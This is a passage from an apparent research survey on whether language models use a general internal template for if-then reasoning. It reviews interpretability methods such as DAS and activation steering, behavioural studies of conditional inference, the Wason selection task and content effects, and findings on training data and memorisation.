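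Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of replacing the learned part with that of replacing the whole vector at the same place, which doesn't require settling this dispute. Replacing the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the model alone. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model reads a film review. Replacing the whole final vector with one from a review of the opposite opinion necessarily has the same effect as replacing the review. Replacing only a single direction found by DAS has about three times that effect.

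A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of separate parts approximately add up. If the whole has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. DAS leaves out the part with the opposing effect because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess at the final vector disappeared in fourteen models.

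A more serious problem for locating a routine is that DAS also found effects in places where replacing the whole vector had no clear effect. This happened at 4,300 of 4,630 such places in six models. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating grammatical information, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole vector. But after subtracting each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS does no better on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

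A useful check is to report the whole vector's effect next to the effect of any learned direction, and to discount the learned direction's effect where the whole vector has none. This catches exaggerated effects, but a direction can have a reasonably sized effect and still represent the wrong variable.

### Alignments with untrained models

DAS only rotates the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if more complicated transformations are allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for it. One of the assumptions is that the activations still contain all the information in the input. A sufficiently powerful transformation can then compute whether the lamp is red and change the activations so that the model gives the right answer. Because the reasoning happens in the transformation, almost any model could pass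 the test.

The researchers also found this in practice, using the two-name task and Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. But with a complex transformation, the alignment was almost perfect at every step, including before training, when the parameters were still random. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

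One response is to allow only rotations and similar linear transformations. In the same experiment, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But even a linear transformation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so this restriction doesn't guarantee a sound result. Geiger and colleagues had also tried DAS on random networks, where it did no better than chance on small ones but became more accurate when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful baseline for any such experiment. If DAS finds "the condition is met" equally well in the trained and untrained models, the finding doesn't reflect what the model learned.

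A different response is to require the alignment to generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the transformation on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They take this as a sign that generalisation should be central to such analyses. Wu and colleagues make a similar demand, criticising another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments for training a direction on a single pair of facts, since this may produce a direction that only returns the source's answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also connect generalisation and prediction with the question of which transformations to allow. For conditionals, this means fitting the transformation on sentences about lamps and doors and testing it on sentences about bells and cats, which is a more demanding version of the test with held-out fillers.

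### Causal effect and invariance

Even a direction that the model uses may belong to a narrow routine. A direction has a causal effect if changing it changes the answer in the kind of prompt where the researcher found it. It is invariant if it still has the same effect when the words, format or language change. Researchers have to test for invariance to distinguish one general template from several narrow ones.

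Suppose a researcher finds one direction for "the condition is met" using English sentences to complete, another using yes-or-no questions, and a third using German sentences. Each gives the right answer in 90% of swaps within its own format. These causal results are compatible with both a shared template and a separate routine for each format. The researcher then tries each direction in the other two formats. If accuracy stays near 90%, the model probably uses one representation for all three. If it drops to 10%, the model may have three separate routines that do the same thing.

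Wu and colleagues found evidence of transfer in Alpaca, a language model from 2023. Interchange accuracies on a simple reasoning task were around 85%, even in tests quite different from the examples used to find the alignment. Transfer to new names failed in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, though the transformation was at fault there and not necessarily the model.

To test whether a component is part of a general template, researchers can find one, such as an attention head, that matters for one set of conditionals, then disable it or replace its output on conditionals with other words and formats. A head that matters every time may still do different things in different prompts, so researchers should also check what information it moves. The results can also depend on the tool used to find the component. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations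 down into many simple features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features that respond to a single word. Features from some families of autoencoder were important for predicting that word. With another family, the word returned to within twice its original rank in the model's predictions at least 96% of the time.

Transfer can also succeed without a template for conditionals. A direction that makes the model repeat a word from earlier in the prompt would work for conditionals in any format. It would also make the model answer "locked" after "The lamp is red or the door is locked. The lamp is red. So the door is", even though these premises don't establish whether the door is locked. The researcher should include sentences like this, where a template for conditionals would have no effect.

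A transfer can also fail when the model uses the same routine for both prompts. In a longer prompt, or one in another language, the model might do the same computation a few layers later or at a different word. The researcher should try nearby layers and positions before concluding that there are two routines.

### A worked design

The following hypothetical experiment combines these tests and varies the training data, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

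The researcher invents 500 simple clauses, such as "the lamp is red", each with an opposite, such as "the lamp is green". The researcher uses 400 of these clauses in conditionals. The other 100 appear only in sentences that aren't conditionals, so that the model still learns the words.

Each training corpus has one million short passages, each containing a conditional, a sentence about whether the antecedent is true, and a sentence about the consequent. In half the passages, the antecedent and consequent are both true. In the other half, the antecedent is false and the consequent is true half the time, so simply repeating the consequent gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all passages. Half of the conditionals have the form "If p, q" and the rest "q if p".

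The corpora differ in how many distinct conditionals they contain:

| Distinct conditionals | Passages for each | Conditionals in which each clause appears |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2,500 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100 |

Each has two versions. In the version with tied roles, 200 clauses appear only as antecedents and the other 200 only as consequents. In the one with free roles, every clause appears as both. A seventh corpus, the control, has no conditionals. It uses the same clauses in sentences of the form "p or q", and the word "if" appears only in sentences like "She asked if the lamp was red". The other six corpora also include some "or" and "asked if" sentences, so that every model is trained on these words. Training five models on each corpus, with different random starting values, gives 35 models that differ only in their corpus and starting values.

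The table shows idealised predictions for a model with a template, one with separate rules, and one that only copies. Each percentage is the probability of the stated consequent compared with its opposite, so 50% means the two are equally likely.

| Test | Shared template | Separate rules | Copying the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair of familiar clauses, antecedent true | Near 100% | Near 50% | Near 100% |
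| New pair of familiar clauses, antecedent false | Near 50% | Near 50% | Near 100% |
| Clauses never seen in a conditional, antecedent true | Near 100% | Near 50% | Near 100% |
| Clauses with tied roles, now in the opposite role, antecedent true | Near 100% | Near 50% | Near 100% |
| "p or q", with p true (probability of q) | Near 50% | Near 50% | Near 100% |
| Probe for "the antecedent is true", tested on new clauses | Accurate, with high selectivity | Near chance | Near chance |
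| DAS swap from "antecedent true" to "antecedent false", tested on new clauses | Rises from 50% to near 100%, with no more effect than the whole vector | Works only for the clauses used to find it | No change, already near 100% |
| Same DAS direction, found with "If p, q" and used in "q if p" | Works as well as before | Fails | No change |

Each of the two DAS rows separates all three kinds of model by itself. The five behavioural rows together give each kind a distinct pattern, but no single one separates all three. A copier looks like a template when the antecedent is true, and separate rules look like a template when it is false.

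Comparing the corpora would then show what kind of training leads to a template. A model trained on 400 conditionals, with 2,500 passages for each, can do well in training by memorising the conditionals. Memorising 20,000 takes much more storage, so a shared routine may be the easier solution. If tied roles are an obstacle, models trained on them should do well in every row except the one where the clauses change roles. They would have learned a partial template that works for new combinations of clauses, but only when each clause is in its usual place.

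The control models are the baseline for every row. Suppose DAS gives the intended answer in 70% of swaps in the models trained on conditionals and 65% in the control models. Then most of that 70% must come from copying or from the method itself. If the control models instead scored close to chance, the 70% would be good evidence that training on conditionals made the difference.

Some results would still be hard to interpret. For example, a model might match the template column in all five behavioural rows but fail the tests with DAS. It could have a template that DAS missed because the routine is spread over several positions or takes a form that a rotation can't isolate. It could also have many narrower routines that together cover every clause in the test. Telling these apart would require more clauses, more formats, or a better way of looking inside the model.

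## How models interpret if-then sentences and draw conclusions from them

Most studies of commercial language models examine only the models' answers. These answers can show how a model interprets "if", which fallacies it commits, and how much the subject matter affects its conclusions.

### The mistakes of the 2024 models

In 2024, Holliday and colleagues asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences. One question was whether we can infer "Mary was not at the wedding" from "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Sue was not at the wedding". Some questions tested modus ponens, modus tollens, the two corresponding fallacies, and one-premise fallacies such as inferring "If q, p" from "If p, q". Others tested inferences with "or", "might" and "must". Each kind of inference had 20 ordinary versions and 20 with nonsense words.

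The table gives the accuracy of five models on the inferences whose validity isn't in dispute. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3% | 88.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |

Every model made some basic mistakes, though not all of them involved "if". For example, almost every model concluded that because the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places at once.

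These scores don't describe the frontier systems of late 2026, which write computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems. Such a proof can contain very many conditional steps, and the checker rejects it if any step is invalid. The 2024 results are still useful because the pattern of mistakes gives some indication of how the models reached their answers.

Across all the inferences, the models' answers to the nonsense questions correlated strongly (0.85) with their answers to the ordinary ones. For example, a model that accepted a fallacy about weddings usually accepted the same fallacy about flugels. This part of the results supports the idea that the models use a general routine that works whatever words fill the sentence.

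Some mistakes suggest that models applied a rule too widely. Suppose Fido is either inside or outside, and nobody knows which. Then it's true that if Fido is not inside, he must be outside. It's not true that Fido must be outside, because he might be inside. It doesn't follow that he is inside, although the argument looks like modus tollens. Many models accepted arguments of this form. Some of them rejected the same arguments when the second premise was "Fido might not be outside", even though they agreed in other questions that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent. We would expect this from a routine that matches the wording "If p, q" followed by "not q", since "not must" fits that pattern and "might not" doesn't.

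Modus ponens has a similar exception. In a basketball tournament that only three teams can win, the Lakers are the favourites, the Warriors are second and the Celtics are far behind. It's certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It's also likely that the Warriors won't win. But it isn't likely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, because the Warriors would probably win instead. When they had to answer immediately, the models that did best on the other questions all answered that this conclusion follows. A template that accepts every p and q, including a q that is itself a conditional, would lead to this mistake. People generally don't make it, so a template that matched human reasoning would need some limit on which sentences can fill p and q.

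### Everyday "if" and the truth table

The 2024 models did not treat "if" as the material conditional. On the material reading, "If you strike the match, it will light" implies "If you soak the match and strike it, it will light". The first is true only if you don't strike the match or it lights, and in either case the second is also true. People reject this inference, and so did most of the models.

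More recent models often accept another odd result of the truth table, that a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which had extra training in working through problems at length before answering, and three models without it. The reasoning models got every modus ponens and modus tollens question right. But they rejected only 1.3% of arguments that infer a conditional from the falsity of its antecedent, such as "2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". The other models rejected 40% when prompted to reason step by step. In one response, a Qwen model rewrote the conditional as "not P or Q" and appealed to the truth table.

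The extra training is a likely cause, because two of the reasoning models each share a base model with one of the non-reasoning models. On a set that combined these arguments with a similar paradox about obligations, the Qwen3 reasoning model rejected 2.5% and its counterpart rejected 66.7%. The Olmo 3.1 reasoning model rejected 22.5% and its counterpart rejected 42.5%.

Instructions only partly changed the models' behaviour. The study included six kinds of argument where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday answer 9% of the time by default and 49% when the prompt asked for an intuitive interpretation. It gave the formal answer 97% of the time when asked for strict formal logic. Only one of the six kinds concerns conditionals, and the study took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and language, not from a survey.

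This difference in how models interpret "if" is not evidence for or against a template. The truth-table and everyday readings differ on when a conditional is true, but modus ponens and modus tollens are valid under both, so the same routine for drawing conclusions works with either.

### "Only if" and biscuit readings

People often hear more in a conditional than its literal meaning. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" sounds like an offer to pay only if you mow the lawn. Linguists call this a perfected reading, because the listener strengthens "if" to "if and only if". The philosopher J. L. Austin gave a different kind of example in 1956: "If you're hungry, there are biscuits on the sideboard." The biscuits are there whether or not you're hungry, and linguists call sentences like this biscuit conditionals.

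*Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) sketches an explanation of the biscuit reading. Listeners already assume that hunger has no effect on where the biscuits are. They would be surprised if the speaker meant to connect the two, so they look for another interpretation that makes the sentence reasonable.

The three readings differ when the antecedent is false:

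| Reading | What follows if the antecedent is false |
|---|---|
| Literal | Nothing about the consequent |
| Perfected | The consequent is false |
| Biscuit | The consequent is true anyway |

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to compare 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one example, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", but nobody has mowed the lawn. The expected answer to whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says, is "no". In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John isn't hungry. The expected answer to whether there is pizza is "yes".

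People gave the perfected answer more than 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, and the biscuit answer about 57% of the time for sentences like the one about pizza. The models, which the researchers tested in October and November 2025, mostly had one of two profiles:

- **Truth table throughout.** Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the literal meaning for both kinds of sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 11% of the time for standard conditionals and 3% for biscuit conditionals.
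- **"If and only if" throughout.** Eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, strengthened both kinds. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer 97% of the time for standard conditionals and 17% for biscuit conditionals.

The other five models fit neither profile. Falcon 7B, for instance, tended to answer "yes" to everything. Results were similar in all four languages, and neither reasoning training nor architecture predicted how well a model did.

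A fixed reading is some evidence for a shared routine. If a model had a separate rule for each subject, we wouldn't expect it to treat promises about money and remarks about pizza the same way, let alone in four languages. But a model could also produce the "if and only if" profile by simply answering "no" whenever it finds a negative sentence. The contexts that matter contain such a sentence, for example one stating that John is not hungry, so this model would be right about the money and wrong about the pizza. The control questions don't rule this out. Their contexts already state whether the consequent is true, so a model can answer them without using the conditional.

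If a model interprets if-then sentences differently depending on context, that wouldn't be evidence against a general template. People may use context to decide which meaning the speaker intends, then use the same routine to draw a conclusion. A model could have a good routine for drawing conclusions but be poor at deciding which meaning is intended.

The scoring is also open to objection. Read literally, Mary's sentence leaves open whether Paul got the money, since she might have paid him for cooking dinner. The right answer on that reading is "We can't tell", but the study counts only "no" as correct. The researchers also sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false. A low score for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 therefore means that the model didn't draw the extra inference that most people draw, not that it reasoned badly. The models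 still differ from people in this respect, and Morosi and colleagues describe them as reliable on the logical part of the task.

"No" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "No, Paul didn't get the money" or "No, that doesn't follow from what Mary says". A model that used "no" in the second sense would answer "no" about both the money and the pizza, and the study would classify it as reading "if" as "if and only if". Some models in the two groups may therefore share the same literal reading and differ only in how they express it. Asking whether Paul could have got the money without mowing the lawn, for example, would distinguish the literal reading from "if and only if".

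### Wason's selection task

In 1966, the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle that tests whether people know what would make a conditional false. Four cards show a 7, an even number, an uppercase D and a lowercase d. The rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule?

The answer is 7 and d, because only an odd number with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Turning over the D is pointless, since the rule allows any number behind an uppercase letter. Fewer than 10% of people choose the right pair, and a common answer is 7 and D. People do much better with rules about duties. For "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", more of them see that they need to check both the case with spilled blood and the nurse without gloves.

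Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models 80 problems about duties and 80 with descriptive rules, which link arbitrary things like numbers and letters. An answer counted as right only if the model chose exactly the two correct cards. Every model did better on duties with every type of prompt. The table shows five of them, with a prompt that asked for the answer without examples:

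| Model | Rules about duties | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

A template that ignored content would do equally well on both, so the gap looks like evidence against such a template. However, part of the gap may come from how the puzzles are worded. In one, the rule is that if a card doesn't show a musical note, there is no word for a feeling on the other side. The official answer is to turn over "%" and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also turned over "Fast", which the study counts as a mistake. But "Fast" isn't a musical note either, and the basic prompt doesn't mention that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, so the models were right to check that card.

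Qwen3-32B's mistakes on descriptive rules fit this explanation. When the antecedent contained "not", the model chose the card with a true consequent, which is supposedly unnecessary, in 30% or 55% of problems, depending on whether the consequent also contained "not". Without "not" in the antecedent, it chose that card in 5% or 10%. This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the problems about duties, because their cards describe parts of a situation, such as the weather and a guard's actions.

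The study also compared two explanations of why people and models choose the wrong cards. Wason thought people choose 7 and D because they look for cases that confirm the rule, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A later explanation is matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards the rule mentions while overlooking "not". To distinguish them, we can change the rule so that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter on the other side. The confirming cards are now 7 and d. But people still tend to choose 7 and D, as matching bias predicts, which is the right answer to the new puzzle.

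The models' mistakes on duties also fit matching bias better than confirmation bias. Checking a rule always requires the card that shows a false consequent. Llama 3.3 chose this card every time when the rule mentioned what was on it, but only 47.5% of the time when the rule didn't. It chose the unnecessary card with a true consequent 62.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on it and never when it didn't. Confirmation bias would lead the model to choose that card often in both cases. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, which made almost no mistakes on duties. On descriptive rules, the reasoning models chose unnecessary cards more often when the rule didn't mention what was on them, which is the opposite of matching bias.

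Matching bias is more direct evidence against a general template than the difference between duties and descriptive rules is. A model with this bias selects whatever the rule mentions and ignores the word "not", much like the copiers in the toy vocabulary.

### Plausible conclusions and valid arguments

A content effect occurs when the subject matter or its plausibility changes a judgement about logical form. People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency in language models. The tendency was strong for syllogisms (arguments from two premises about categories) and weak for simpler inferences.

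Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this effect in ten models and looked for its cause in their activations. They asked the models to judge whether each of 1,280 syllogisms was valid. Half the syllogisms had true conclusions and half had false ones. For example, "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats" is valid although its conclusion is false.

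The content-effect score compares accuracy (A) on four groups of arguments:

content effect = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

Here "plausible" means the conclusion is true in the real world. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it determines every answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, its accuracies in the four groups, in the order they appear in the formula, were 100%, 60.9%, 98.0% and 67.5%. The two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so the score is 0.348.

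Step-by-step reasoning reduced the score to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and to 0.014, from 0.213, for Qwen3-14B. It also reduced content effects significantly across all ten models.

These results are about syllogisms, not conditionals. "All dogs are canines" is similar in meaning to "If something is a dog, it is a canine", but a model may process the two sentences differently. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests conditionals more directly. Its benchmark includes if-then rules, such as one about which students must submit assignments, in all four inference forms, with sensible, implausible and nonsense versions of each form. It found content effects in reasoning about both duties and knowledge, though the benchmark also contains many arguments without conditionals.

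### Directions for "valid" and "true"

To find out how plausibility could affect judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared what happens inside a model when it judges an argument and when it judges a single statement. They saved the residual-stream vector at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they averaged the vectors from arguments that the model judged valid and subtracted the average from those it judged invalid:

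validity direction = average("valid") − average("invalid")

They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way from statements that the model judged true or false. Adding or subtracting these vectors at some late layers as the model ran could reverse nearly all of its answers, but doing so at early layers reversed almost none.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. The validity direction was much less similar to directions from two other yes-or-no judgements, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

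Each direction also affected answers on the other task. Adding the plausibility vector in certain late layers often changed "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity vector likewise changed "false" to "true". Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

This suggests that a model uses partly the same internal signal for "this follows" and "this is true". But the vectors come from just before the answer, so they may reflect how the model reaches a verdict more than how it evaluates the argument. Two kinds of positive verdict could look alike at this stage even if the model reached them in different ways. The two comparison tasks make it less likely that the overlap is just a general "yes" signal, but they don't show where the model processes the argument.

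Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but left the overlap about as large as before, so the overlap alone can't explain the size of the effect. The written steps may give the model stronger evidence about validity, so that plausibility has less influence on the verdict.

Changing a model's activations can also reduce the content effect, without any written reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation during the validity task, subtracted the average during the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. The content effect score fell from 0.348 to 0.072 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the intervention mostly evened out its mistakes between plausible and implausible conclusions. *Mitigating Content Effects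 on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also reduced content effects by changing activations, but obtained its vectors by comparing correct answers with ones that followed plausibility.

### No template, or one mixed with belief?

A content effect could mean that a model has no template, or that its answer combines a template's output with what it believes about the conclusion. The accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B help to decide between these. If we convert them into how often the model answered "valid", we get:

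| Conclusion | Valid argument | Invalid argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 100% | 32.5% | 67.5 points |
| Implausible | 60.9% | 2.0% | 58.9 points |

The model responded to both the form of the argument and the plausibility of its conclusion, and form had the larger effect. Validity changed the rate by about 63 points on average, while plausibility changed it by about 35. If the model had judged only by plausibility, the two figures in each row would be the same. With step-by-step reasoning, the average effect of validity rose to about 89 points.

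Several narrow routines could produce the same sensitivity to form, and so could clues such as which combinations of "all", "some" and "no" usually make a valid argument. In either case, plausibility could affect a model's output in the same way.

Evidence from inside a smaller model supports the idea that models combine a word-independent routine with belief. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines how GPT-2 Medium continues "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and identifies a group of attention heads that solve the problem by correcting an initial mistake, the answer B. Some heads favour B because it followed "all A are" the first time. Others detect that B has appeared twice and suppress it. Later heads then copy C to the final position.

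The researchers looked for this group of heads using only letters, and then tested it on sentences with real words. They did this in two ways, by disabling these heads and by disabling all the others:

| Content of the argument | These heads disabled | Only these heads left |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Performance falls | Performance recovers |
| True premises ("All men are humans") | Performance falls | Performance largely recovers |
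| False premises ("All people are blond") | Performance falls | Performance doesn't fully recover |

So the same heads are necessary for all three kinds of content, as we would expect if the model used a shared routine. But when the premises are false, the model also depends on heads outside the group, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these carry knowledge about the particular words. In another test, they replaced the subject of the argument (A), which shouldn't affect the choice between B and C. On average, this didn't change the model's preference for the right answer when the argument used letters, but it weakened that preference when the argument used real words.

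Even without the influence of belief, this routine is not a general rule of logic. GPT-2 Medium completed only 67% of these arguments correctly, and the group of heads fully accounted for its performance on only a few of the 15 valid forms of syllogism. Suppressing a repeated word also doesn't check whether a conclusion follows. After "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", a routine of this kind might suppress B and output C, although these premises don't establish that any A is a C.

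## Why varied training data might produce a shared template

The attention heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for syllogisms came from ordinary next-token training. The argument that such training could also produce a template for conditionals has four premises:

1. There are too many conditionals for a model to store a separate rule for each.
2. A shared routine makes the model's predictions more accurate.
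3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the prediction error, arrives at this routine.
4. The routine is general, so it also works for conditionals unlike those in the training data.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. For example, gradient descent might never produce a shared routine even if one would improve predictions, or it might produce one that works only for familiar words.

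### How many conditionals a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own transformers, which memorised random labels.

If antecedents and consequents come from a list of a million clauses, storing which consequent goes with a known antecedent takes at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store about 180 million conditionals, if it stores nothing else. A corpus of ten trillion words has about 500 billion sentences of twenty words each. If one in a hundred of them is a new conditional, the corpus contains five billion conditionals, which is far more than this model can store but well below the 180 billion that a model with a trillion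 parameters could store.

The first premise is therefore doubtful for conditionals in weights, at least in the largest models. Even with a template, a model has to store the content of each conditional. The premise is much stronger for conditionals in context. Two conditionals contain four clauses, so a list of a million clauses gives about 10²⁴ ways to fill them.

Running out of room to memorise examples may push a model towards a shared routine. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that models memorise until their capacity is full and then start "grokking". In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones.

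### What a template adds to prediction

A template reduces the training loss only where it improves the prediction of the next token. Suppose a text contains the conditional about the lamp, followed by the statement that the lamp is red, and the next word is either "locked" or "open". A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit (−log₂ 0.5). A model with a template might give "locked" a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. If such a word occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the template lowers the average loss by about 0.0001 bits per token.

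That gain is tiny. The models in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) had 254 million parameters and a final loss of about 3.5 bits per token, so the template would reduce their loss by about 0.003%. But average loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Two of these models, first trained on different artificial data, reached the same loss on ordinary text, but one scored 87.4% on a set of 17 language tasks and the other scored 80.3%. A routine that also helped with other kinds of text would reduce the loss more than a routine that only applied if-then sentences.

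A shared routine has no advantage over a shortcut that predicts the training text equally well. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, using a task in which a trigger word appears twice among random words. After the second trigger, the model has to repeat the word that followed the first. In training, the same number of random words, ℓ, comes before the first trigger and between the two trigger-and-answer pairs. The second trigger is therefore at position 2ℓ + 3, and the word to copy is at position ℓ + 2. A model can find this word from the second trigger's position alone, without looking for the first trigger. The shortcut works for every training sequence but fails when the two runs of random words differ in length.

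Kawata and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that the variety of gaps determines which solution it learns. They measure this variety with

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all ℓ)

where q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. If the gap is always 10, R is 1. If it is equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 19, R is about 0.14. When R is low enough, the model learns an induction head and copies correctly whatever the gaps. When R is too high, it relies on position and fails on some new sequences.

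The R it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trigger words, so adding trigger words makes the general solution harder to learn. Variety therefore helps only if it makes the shortcut fail. For conditionals, a corpus with many subjects might still teach a shortcut if the fact always came right after the rule.

### An experiment with repetition patterns

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested how the variety of the training data affects what a network learns. They trained transformers of the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on short puzzles. Each puzzle has a three-word example followed by the first two words of another:

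| Rule | Example | Start of the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | fish chair fish | lamp river | lamp |
| ABB | fish chair chair | lamp river | river |

The real puzzles used arbitrary tokens, which changed between prompts. A model can solve them by checking whether the third word repeats the first or the second, then repeating the corresponding word from the new pair.

Li and Webb found that three attention heads in an early layer of the puzzle models detect the rule. At the third word, these heads attend to the earlier copy of the same word. Their outputs are similar whenever the rule is the same, even if the words differ. Later layers then use the rule to select one of the last two words. Pretrained language models also have heads like these three, called symbol abstraction heads.

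To measure how far a model represents the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb swapped roles inside it. Let z(ℓ) be the residual-stream vector at the third word after layer ℓ. They averaged this vector over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e_A(ℓ), and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same words to get e_B(ℓ). Then they ran the model on a new ABA prompt and changed the vector at every layer at once:

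z(ℓ) ← z(ℓ) − e_A(ℓ) + e_B(ℓ)

For an ABB prompt, they swapped the two averages. The words in the prompt stayed the same, but if the model represents the rule independently of the words, it should now follow the other rule and answer "river" instead of "lamp" in the ABA example above. The flip rate is the share of test prompts for which the model gives exactly the other rule's answer.

The test prompts had different words from those used to compute the averages, so the flip rate partly measures transfer to new words. Unlike DAS, the method doesn't search for a direction that gives the desired answer, so it is less likely to create the effect it measures.

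The flip rate rose with variety in all four comparisons. Li and Webb generally measured it when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

| What they varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, with 10,000 words | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Near 100% from 500 words |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
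| Share of words tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are tied |

The last comparison is the most informative. When all words are tied to a role, half of them appear only as A and half only as B. One shortcut is to look only at the third word and, if that word is an A-word, answer with the first word of the new pair, or with the second if it is a B-word. The models' ordinary test accuracy stayed near its maximum however many words were tied to a role, so a test with new prompts of the usual kind would have missed the change in how the models solved the task.

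Two of the other comparisons changed something besides variety. With only 200 examples, a model sees at most 800 of the 10,000 words, so it may fail on new prompts because it doesn't know the words, even if it has learned something about the rule. The ten rules were five-word patterns, such as ABABA and ABCBA, while the two rules were three-word patterns, so the higher flip rate might be partly due to length.

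A low flip rate also doesn't show that a model has separate rules. The intervention changes only the third word's vector, and a model could compare the words at a later position instead. With 50 words, a model could also learn a separate check for each word ("Does *fish* appear twice?"), which would be much closer to a collection of separate rules. Li and Webb say only that the early solution is based on simple statistics of the words.

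The task involves repetition patterns, with no "if" and nothing that is true or false, so it bears on conditionals only by analogy. The most similar step in applying a conditional is checking whether a stated fact matches the antecedent, which also requires a comparison that works for any words. A template for conditional reasoning would need to do much more, such as distinguishing "if" from "only if".

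A second task in the same study is somewhat closer, because it resembles finding the right conditional when a prompt contains two. A model reads two names with their attributes, followed by one of the names, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and has to answer "tall". The flip rate was 23% with five words and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. Tying every word to one role reduced the rate from 100% to 44%. But a model could also solve this task by finding the earlier "Bob" and copying the next word, like the better copier in the toy vocabulary.

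### Longer training and simpler networks

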